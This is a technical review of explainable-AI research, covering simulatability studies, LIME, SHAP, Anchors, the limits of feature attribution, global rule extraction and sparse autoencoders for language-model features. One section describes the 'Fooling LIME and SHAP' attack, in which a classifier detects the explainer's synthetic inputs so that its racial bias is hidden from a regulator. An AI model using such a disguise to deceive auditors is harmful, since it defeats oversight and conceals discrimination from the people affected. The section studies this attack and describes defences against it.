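When a model is too complex to read, a user may get short explanations of its individual predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They collected over 2,100 answers from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The study used two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

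Earlier tests of this kind were too easy to pass. Some explanations contain the model's output, so participants can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, they can also score well by answering the question themselves. Hase and Bansal designed tests to prevent both. Students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs. In a counterfactual version, students saw an explanation of one prediction and then predicted the model's output on an edited copy of that input.

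Of the five kinds of explanation, only two clearly helped anywhere. LIME, which lists a few features (five in this case) with estimated weights, raised accuracy on the personal records by 11 points, from an average of 71% before explanations. On film reviews it added one point, which could easily be chance. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. These are two significant results among 20 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one, so both need repeating.

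LIME may have helped more with the records because they always have the same columns. A student who learns that education matters for one person can use that for the next, whereas two film reviews may share few important words.

Students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them on edited inputs. A combination of several methods was among the best rated but brought no clear improvement. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that ratings measure how convincing an explanation is.

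*Simulation* is also different from answering correctly. In a user study of explanations that point to parts of a bird, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts an answer as successful simulation if it matches the model's choice, even when the model is wrong, so a participant who identifies the bird correctly can fail.

### Language models in place of human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use other models in place of human readers. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, with the same architecture as the original, to predict the original's outputs with the help of explanations, and trains another without them. The difference in their performance is used to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. Unlike Hase and Bansal's students, the model trained with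 explanations also receives explanations of the test inputs.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can predict a text classifier's outputs well while hardly using the explanations. They tested this on several classifiers, including one that assigns a profession to a short biography. Each classifier got half the test texts wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. On several data sets, the language models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time with no explanations, given only a task description and the class names. To do that, they must have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of its mistakes, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

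Explanations made little difference to these scores. When the choice was between dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation linked dentists to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed only words that count against the class, such as "professor" and "scholarship". The average score was 0.712 with either. Overall, explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four language models and lowered the fourth's. The gains were clearest for labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a reader's own answer is a poor guide.

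One remedy is to replace the class names with labels like "Class 1", so that readers must learn what each label means from the explanations. Poché and colleagues tried this with an explanation that only reveals the real name behind each label. It beat every other method they tested, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such an explanation as a check, using more of the classifier's mistakes as test cases, and comparing several language models.

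Other studies from 2026 apply simulation tests to the explanations that language models write about themselves. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these explanations with lists of important features put into words and, like Hase and Bansal, uses changed inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human participants and language models as judges. This seems wise given what Poché and colleagues found, since a language model's high score is weak evidence that a person would understand the explanation.

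### Noticing when the model is wrong

One reason to want a predictable model is that users should be able to catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with two flats at the end of their first experiment. A formula that adds $350,000 for every bathroom will badly overprice a small flat with too many bathrooms for its size. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom flat that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. People with a model estimated this flat's price less accurately than people without one, and those who could see the model's weights did worse than those who could not.

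The other flat was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at $1.5 million. People who saw the two-feature formula priced it at $1.48 million on average, barely correcting the model. The other three groups' averages were between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. The second experiment gave a similar result for this flat.

The researchers had expected visible weights to help, and they offer two reasons why the opposite happened. First, people who can simulate a model well have just calculated its excessive price themselves and may stay close to that number, whereas people who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed that the model accounted for the odd layout, so they started from a lower guess. Second, visible weights put more on the screen, which may distract people from the layout. In the third experiment, where people priced every flat before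 seeing the model, visible weights did no detectable harm.

The fourth experiment tested 800 new people on only the two-feature model and left out the step in which they guessed its prediction. The harm returned, so people anchoring on their own simulations cannot fully explain it. Half the participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives their average estimates.

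| One bedroom, three bathrooms | Model's price | Visible weights | Hidden weights | Visible weights, with message | Hidden weights, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the message, people who could see the weights stayed $110,000 closer to the model's inflated price on both flats than people who couldn't. The message closed this gap for the larger flat and cut it to $50,000 for the smaller one, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. This fits the idea that people who saw the weights had overlooked the layout, but the message also told them to consider the layout, so it may have worked partly as an instruction. In practice, someone would also have to recognize an unusual case before flagging it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training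 a separate model to detect such cases, or asking people for their own estimate first.

Readable weights can still help people find errors when they look for them. The researchers designed their misleading flats by reading the formula and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price.

Wong and colleagues found a less obvious fault in the same way. They examined two toxicity classifiers built on the language model BERT. One treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as evidence that a comment was toxic, and its successor was trained further to remove that bias. When they gave the successor a sparse last layer, they saw that the extra training had reversed the bias instead of removing it. Identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, and they made up 43% of the words associated with the successor's features for *non-toxic* comments.

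To confirm this, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse classifier had caught. It then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The successor with its ordinary dense layer did the same for 62.2% of these comments, although the problem is much harder to see in its weights. The three examples they print had toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52, just above the cut-off of 0.5, so some of these reversals may reflect small changes in score. Even so, reading the sparse layer helped them find a fault that the dense classifier shares.

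They also found that they could correct over 30% of the sparse photograph classifier's mistakes by setting a single feature to zero. Annotators reported seeing the top feature for the wrong class in 71% of misclassified photographs, and a random feature in 17%. People could often see the feature that had caused a mistake, but only after the researchers had picked out both the mistake and the feature.

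These results probably differ from those for the flats because the tasks were different. An investigator can spend hours with a short list of features and test each suspicion, while a user sees one case on the screen and has to give a price. Fewer features make a model easier to simulate and give an investigator less to check, but there is no good evidence that they make users better at spotting a bad prediction. The participants were mostly online workers and students who spent one short session with an unfamiliar model. A doctor who used the same seven rules every day might learn where they fail, but none of these experiments tested that.

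## Can a short explanation be trusted when the model itself is complex?

A bank's model may combine a thousand decision trees, far too many to read, and yet only three or four features may matter to its verdict on one applicant. LIME, the method behind the weighted feature lists that Hase and Bansal gave their students, relies on this possibility. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works with any model, because it only has to send inputs to the model and record the outputs:

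1. LIME makes many altered copies of the input. It removes random words from a text, greys out random patches of a photograph, or adds random noise to the numbers in a table.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that falls with distance from the original.
4. It fits a linear model with at most K features to the weighted results.

The weights of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

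Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and z is an altered copy of the input. For text and images, g takes only z′ as input, a list of the words or patches that remain. The closeness weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original input and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as an exact copy, and a copy at distance 2σ counts less than 2% as much. Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so it caps the explanation's L0 at K. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso and then refits their weights without a penalty.

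A local linear explanation can fail when a model multiplies its features, as in f = x₁x₂. At the point (1, 3), the output is 3 and its rates of change with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 1, so the linear explanation is 3 + 3(x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 3). At (1.1, 3.1) it predicts 3.4, and the true value is 3.41. At (3, 1) it predicts 7, and the true value is 3. The difference between the model's output and the explanation's prediction is always (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 3), which is zero if only one feature changes, so testing the explanation by changing one feature at a time from (1, 3) would never reveal the error.

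Ribeiro and colleagues write that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, and that a model may be so nonlinear even near the input that no linear explanation is faithful. But a reader who sees only the weights 3 and 1 can't tell how far from the input they apply.

### Dividing up a prediction

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data. With n features, the share of feature i is

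φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i becomes known. The first is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is an average over orderings.

Suppose that in the multiplication example x₁ and x₂ vary independently and each have an average of 2. The average output is 4 when neither value is known, 2 when we know only that x₁ = 1, 6 when we know only that x₂ = 3, and 3 when we know both.

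| Order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first (4 → 2 → 3) | −2 | +1 |
| x₂ first (4 → 6 → 3) | −3 | +2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −2.5 | +1.5 |

The two SHAP values add up to −1, the difference between the prediction of 3 and the average of 4. SHAP gives x₁ a value of −2.5 while LIME gives it a weight of +3, and both are right. LIME's weight is positive because increasing x₁ would raise the output, and the SHAP value is negative because x₁ is currently below average, which lowers this prediction. The negative SHAP value does not mean that lowering x₁ further would raise the output.

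Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine three properties: the features' shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof doesn't show that these shares answer a user's question. Calculating them exactly requires an average for every set of features, over a million for 20 features, so Kernel SHAP estimates them with a weighted regression much like LIME's. It commonly fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it may run the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a 20-square-metre flat with four bathrooms.

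### Rules with a stated range

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a follow-up by LIME's inventors, addresses the problem of knowing which inputs an explanation applies to. LIME may give "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", which would mislead a reader who applied that weight to "not good". The paper proposes explaining predictions with anchors, which are rules such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts a positive review". An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The algorithm adds conditions until precision is at least 95% with high confidence, and it chooses the qualifying rule with the widest coverage.

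For the multiplication model, a suitable rule would be "if x₁ is at least 1 and x₂ is at least 3, the output is at least 3". It has perfect precision, and it does not apply to (3, 1).

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied explanations to new rows from three tables, with three types of model for each. Anchors gave the model's answer 93% to 99.7% of the time. LIME managed 66% to 81% when the simulated user applied it everywhere. When they let the user apply LIME only above a confidence threshold, tuned on the test answers to match the anchors' precision, neither method clearly covered more cases. Much of LIME's disadvantage therefore comes from users not knowing where to stop, and a real user couldn't tune the threshold this way. (Students in a small study were also usually more precise with anchors.)

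Anchors with high precision can have very low coverage. Average coverage ranged from 29% on loan data to 1% for a neural network predicting rearrest. Near a decision boundary, an anchor can become so specific that it almost describes one person. The rule for a man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000 had nine conditions. The stated precision also holds only for the distribution of inputs on which the algorithm measured it.

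### Similar inputs, different explanations

Explanations of two nearly identical inputs can differ sharply even when the model treats the inputs alike. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested for this in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* by searching near each input for the point that maximised the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between close neighbours for a small neural network. Noise that barely changed a digit classifier's confidence sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the largest gradients, have the same problem. One altered photograph of a bull mastiff looked the same as the original and got almost the same probability, 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but its map was very different.

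Some of LIME's instability is sampling noise. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that LIME draws a new neighbourhood on every call, so it can give different explanations for the same input. Drawing more samples should reduce this noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies a version of LIME with continuous perturbations and proves that, as the input changes, the explanation changes no faster than the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the perturbations. A wider spread gives steadier explanations, but they describe a larger region and may fit the original point less well.

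An unstable explanation can still be accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used simple models whose true feature contributions are known, and found LIME the least stable of three methods but the most accurate. A faithful explanation has to change where the model's behaviour changes. In the multiplication example, moving from (1, 3) to (2, 3) should change the weights from 3 and 1 to 3 and 2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves say that whether an explanation should be more stable than its model depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the stable part.

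### Hiding a biased model

Errors in an explanation are a more serious problem when someone can produce them on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a hypothetical company that wants to deploy a racist classifier and expects a regulator to inspect it with these methods. The classifier first checks each input with an ordinary random forest, trained to tell real records from altered ones. It then decides by race alone if the input looks real, and by a harmless feature if the input looks like one of the artificial copies that LIME or SHAP creates.

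Slack and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants. Under LIME, the harmless feature ranked first in the explanation of every test case, and in the example they print, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero. The disguised classifier still made the same decision as the openly racist one on every real test record. SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise removed race from first place in 84% of cases and changed 9% of the decisions. On data about crime in US communities, it removed race from first place in every SHAP explanation but changed 25% of the decisions. The attack depends on a good detector, and a disguise built against LIME did not work against SHAP.

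This attack could go undetected even if users see LIME's estimate of an explanation's faithfulness, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend. LIME computes that estimate from the altered copies, and the explanation may describe the classifier's behaviour on these artificial inputs very well. A regulator with real records should instead compare the decisions for people of different races, which would expose this classifier. More realistic copies would also help, since the detector would find them harder to tell from real inputs, but *Anchors* lists finding such copies as an open problem in some domains. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence.

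### What an attribution cannot settle

Honest models can mislead too. With only one feature, its SHAP value is simply the prediction minus the average prediction. Two models that both predict 5 and average 4 therefore give it the same value, 1, even if one model's output rises at that point and the other's falls. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalise this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose values add up to the prediction's distance from a baseline and that treats separate features separately. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as with neural networks, then for any test of local behaviour based on such values

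specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's guaranteed success rates in the two cases it must tell apart, such as a rising and a falling output. A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 50% for each.

These are worst-case guarantees, so real networks might still be well behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 copies of an input with the feature shifted by up to 10% of its range. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, perhaps because those networks had learned simpler functions, but no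 method did much better than guessing on images.

A SHAP value of zero can also mislead. In the multiplication example, x₁ has a SHAP value of zero at (2, 3) because x₁ is exactly at its average, yet the output rises by 3 for each unit increase in x₁. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a clinical-trials study that took near-zero values to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to patients' survival.

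As a remedy, they suggest testing the model directly. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input, and someone wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features moving together, it takes about 20,000 trials. This is slow, but it tests what the person wanted to know.

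### Rules for the whole model

Some explanations describe a whole model with one set of rules, which has to hold for every input. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with four loan customers. The model predicts repayment for two Californians, aged 27 and 31, and default for two Texans, aged 21 and 22. "If over 25, the model predicts repayment" fits all four cases, and so does "if from California, the model predicts repayment". If the model uses only the state, the age rule is wrong, but the error won't show until the rule is tested on someone like a 40-year-old Texan, for whom the model would predict default.

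MAGIX collects conditions from LIME explanations and combines them into rules with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the rules that carry the most information about the model's outputs. The MAGIX paper measures how often 20 rules matched the model on three kinds of data: real rows, artificial rows with each feature drawn separately at its usual frequencies, and artificial rows with every possible value drawn equally often.

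| Data set | Real rows | Usual frequencies, drawn separately | All values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| NBA | 78% | 77% | 72% |
| Wi-Fi | 95% | 64% | 63% |
| Forest | 71% | 45% | 27% |
| Mushroom | 97% | 72% | 31% |
| Abalone | 90% | 58% | 11% |

Drawing each feature separately breaks links such as the one between age and state, so the drops would be expected if the rules had captured patterns in the data instead of the model. The car data support this explanation because they contain every combination of their six features, so they have no such links to break. But rules about the wrong feature may not account for all of the drops, because the score also counts an input as a failure if no rule applies to it, and a model's behaviour on mushrooms with impossible combinations of features may not follow any short rule. Simplified versions of transformers, the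 networks behind language models, can also fail on new data.

Unlike an ordinary learner, an explainer can label any invented input by running the model. Verma and colleagues added artificial rows to the data from which they derived the rules, without retraining the model. On artificial rows with all values equally likely, the match between the rules and the model rose from 72% to 89% for the NBA data and from 27% to 42% for the forest data. On real rows of the abalone data, however, the match fell from 90% to 79%. The gains may not carry over to other shifts, because they were measured on the same kinds of artificial data that had been added.

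MAGIX is in commercial use. For one financial company, it produces nearly 300 rules a day describing a model that personalises a website. On average, the rules match the model in 71% of cases. Staff switch the model off if a rule appears to break the law. This is a reasonable use of a partial description, but if no rule looks suspicious, staff still know little about what the model does in the other 29% of cases.

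### When an explanation narrows things down

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* what an explanation lets a user conclude with certainty, if the user already knows the type of model and its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other inputs that could not be ruled out before. SHAP fails even this weak test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate each new input in a tiny region and predict anything there without changing the SHAP values at the original input. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has at most five levels, since it then has at most 32 end points and can't adapt so freely.

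Anchors with less than 100% precision also fail for unlimited trees. This standard is stricter than most users need. An anchor with 95% precision may be wrong for any particular input, but someone who relies on it will still be right about 95% of the time on inputs from the same distribution. Anchors with 100% precision pass because they fix the prediction throughout a region.

Gradient explanations leave out how fast the gradient can change. In the multiplication example, the gradient changes by no more than the distance moved. A user who knew this could calculate that the linear explanation's error at (3, 1) is at most half the squared distance, or 4. The prediction of 7 then becomes a range from 3 to 11, which contains the true value of 3. This supports the defenders' view that explanations can be sound within a stated scope, but determining that scope requires knowledge about the model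 that the explanation doesn't include. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations everywhere only if it is already simple.

They accept that uninformative explanations may matter less in debugging, where a person can check each suspicion. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME this way on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation only had to suggest where to look, because the problem could be confirmed in the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

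## How are sparse features found inside a trained neural network?

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so their explanations can include only properties that someone chose to vary. But a language model computes many thousands of internal numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), and some of these may correspond to properties that nobody thought to vary. The obvious way to look for such properties is to examine single neurons. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages that activate one neuron most strongly and checks what they have in common.

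Individual neurons in language models are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one of them is active, we can't tell which of its meanings applies, so a list of active neurons explains little. Some researchers now argue that ordinary neurons were fairly readable all along, but most of the work described here began from the belief that they were not.

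### More features than dimensions

A layer with 512 neurons produces an activation of 512 numbers for each token, which we can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in that space. If several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Early evidence came from the vectors that networks assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

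A neuron is also a direction, the one along its own axis, but the hypothesis doesn't require features to line up with neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason why they often wouldn't. A space with hundreds of dimensions has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but it has room for vastly more that are *almost* at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, because when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

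Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks for which they had chosen the features themselves. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then rebuild the list as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature. In one experiment, five features of different importance had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When features were rarely present, it stored more of them. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, all five got a direction and the directions formed a regular pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

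These results follow from a trade-off. Storing another feature lowers the error whenever that feature appears, but its overlap with other features raises the error through interference. The ReLU removes much of this interference by setting negative readings to zero, and a feature gets a negative reading when its direction points away from that of the active feature. The remaining interference comes mainly from features that are active together, which rarely happens when features are sparse.

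The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, though Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

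### Three features in a plane

A small example shows when we can read overlapping features back. Take three features whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature, we project the activation onto its direction (multiply the matching coordinates and add the products) and then apply a ReLU.

| Active features | Activation | Projections onto d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the ReLU |
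|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| First and second, at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three, at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the reading is exactly right, even though three features share two dimensions. When two are active, each reading is half of what it should be, because each direction has a projection of −0.5 on the other. When all three are active, the directions cancel, so the information is lost.

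Recovery therefore depends on sparsity. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, about one in a hundred of the activations that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% do. Real layers have many features active at once, but they also have thousands of dimensions, so feature directions can be much closer to perpendicular than directions 120 degrees apart, and each pair interferes less.

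A slower method could do better on the second row. Only one combination of two directions with no negative strengths produces (0.5, 0.87), and it has the correct strengths, 1 and 1. But finding the sparsest combination is very hard in general. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot access. They preferred a method that, like the network's own layers, does little more than multiply, add and apply a ReLU.

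### Learning the directions

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn them from activations alone, without labels, while the network under study stays unchanged. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the approach at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues. In its basic form, the SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

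f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns it into f, a list of M numbers, one for each latent, where M is usually much larger than n. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂. Row i of W_enc determines what activates latent i, and column i of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec make up the SAE's dictionary. For the three features in the plane, a suitable SAE would use d₁, d₂ and d₃ as both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, with all biases at zero.

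Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over a large sample of activations. The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The other term charges λ for each unit of latent activity, just as the lasso charges for weight. (It is known as an L1 penalty. The latents are never negative, so their sum equals the sum of their absolute values.)

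Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with meaningless latents, such as two per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values. Even with the penalty, the SAE can halve every latent and double the matching column of W_dec, which halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the latents sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every column at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each latent's term in the penalty by the length of its column.

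### Shrinkage, and ways to avoid it

The L1 penalty shrinks the latents it keeps, as the lasso shrinks weights. Each latent loses roughly the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) stresses that putting the distorted activation back into the language model can also worsen the model's predictions.

A related problem occurs in the encoder, where a bias that removes false readings also shrinks the true ones. Suppose a feature's projection is 2 when the feature is present, but interference produces readings of up to 0.4 when it is absent. A plain ReLU passes these readings on, so the latent is active far too often. Lowering the bias by 0.4 removes them but reduces the 2 to 1.6. The SAE has to detect whether a feature is present separately from estimating how strong it is, and the newer designs do this in different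 ways.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calculates whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler device, the JumpReLU, which sets a reading to zero if it is below a threshold θ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With θ = 0.5, 0.4 becomes 0 and 2 stays 2. Each latent has its own learned threshold. The penalty is now λ times L0, the number of active latents, so each active latent adds λ to the penalty regardless of its strength.

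Counts are difficult to train on because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the few activations very close to the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly would switch the latent off for these activations, which would reduce the penalty by λ each time but usually increase the reconstruction error. Training raises the threshold if, on average, the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

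Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore sets L0 directly, and training only minimises the reconstruction error. This removes the cause of the shrinkage and makes it easy to compare SAEs at the same sparsity.

However, a fixed k allows a comma as many latents as a technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. With k = 50 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 largest latent values wherever they occur, so one token might use 10 latents and another 120. After training, it uses a fixed threshold so the result for one text doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026),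 a survey of 138 studies, reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU.

Matryoshka SAEs address a different fault, called absorption. Suppose one latent represents bridges and another the Golden Gate Bridge. When the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the specific latent can also add the general "bridge" direction, so the SAE can leave the general latent off and use one fewer active latent. The bridge latent then fails to activate for some bridges, even though its name suggests it covers them all. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that each contain the previous one. Because the first group must work without the specialised latents, training encourages its latents to cover general features without exceptions. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*,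 which introduces a large public collection of SAEs, reports using a version of this method to reduce absorption.

### How latents get their names

The latents of a trained SAE are identified only by number. There can be thousands or millions of them, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. The model reads passages that activate a latent, often those that activate it most strongly, and proposes a short description. This description is a hypothesis, so the next step is to test it on text the model did not use to write it.

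Bricken and colleagues gave Claude each description and asked it to predict how active the latent would be on 540 new tokens. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations, and latents scored significantly higher than neurons. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses an easier task, in which a model reads the description and a shuffled list of passages and identifies which ones activate the latent.

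One of Bricken's co-authors also scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The annotator looked at passages from across the full activation range, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one sees only their strongest examples. A score above 8 meant that a latent was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron.

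A latent's weak activations can be much less specific than its strong ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activate this latent, 81% are in Arabic script, but the share ranges from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is very active. The latent also missed some Arabic text, including several examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different Arabic latent was active instead.

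A name based on a latent's strongest examples can therefore overstate how specific the latent is. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates this latent is unrelated to the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already reported that the latent activates more weakly on other landmarks and similar bridges, and it argues that the strongest activations matter most to the model's behaviour. This is a fair defence of the name as a description of what the latent mainly does, but someone who used the latent to detect mentions of the bridge would get many false positives.

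The test can be too lenient. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under an earlier scoring method, the description "the word 'stop'" scores highly because it covers every case in which the latent is active, and the method does little to penalize it for also covering cases in which the latent is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing descriptions on near misses, which here would include "the bus stop". Gao and colleagues tried a stricter approach that takes less compute. It describes latents by short word patterns with gaps and measures both false matches and missed activations. For one latent, 97% of the pattern's matches were correct, but it found only 56% of the activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

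### Scoring an SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out four usual measures, although they doubt that good scores show an SAE has found a model's real features. Automated interpretability, the score for predicting activations from descriptions, is one of them. Another is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

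E means the average over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0. An SAE can score fairly high even if its latents are badly wrong. In the plane with three features, suppose that exactly two features are active at a time, each at strength 1, and that every pair occurs equally often. Projection halves every strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. The squared error is then a quarter of the squared length, and explained variance is still 75%.

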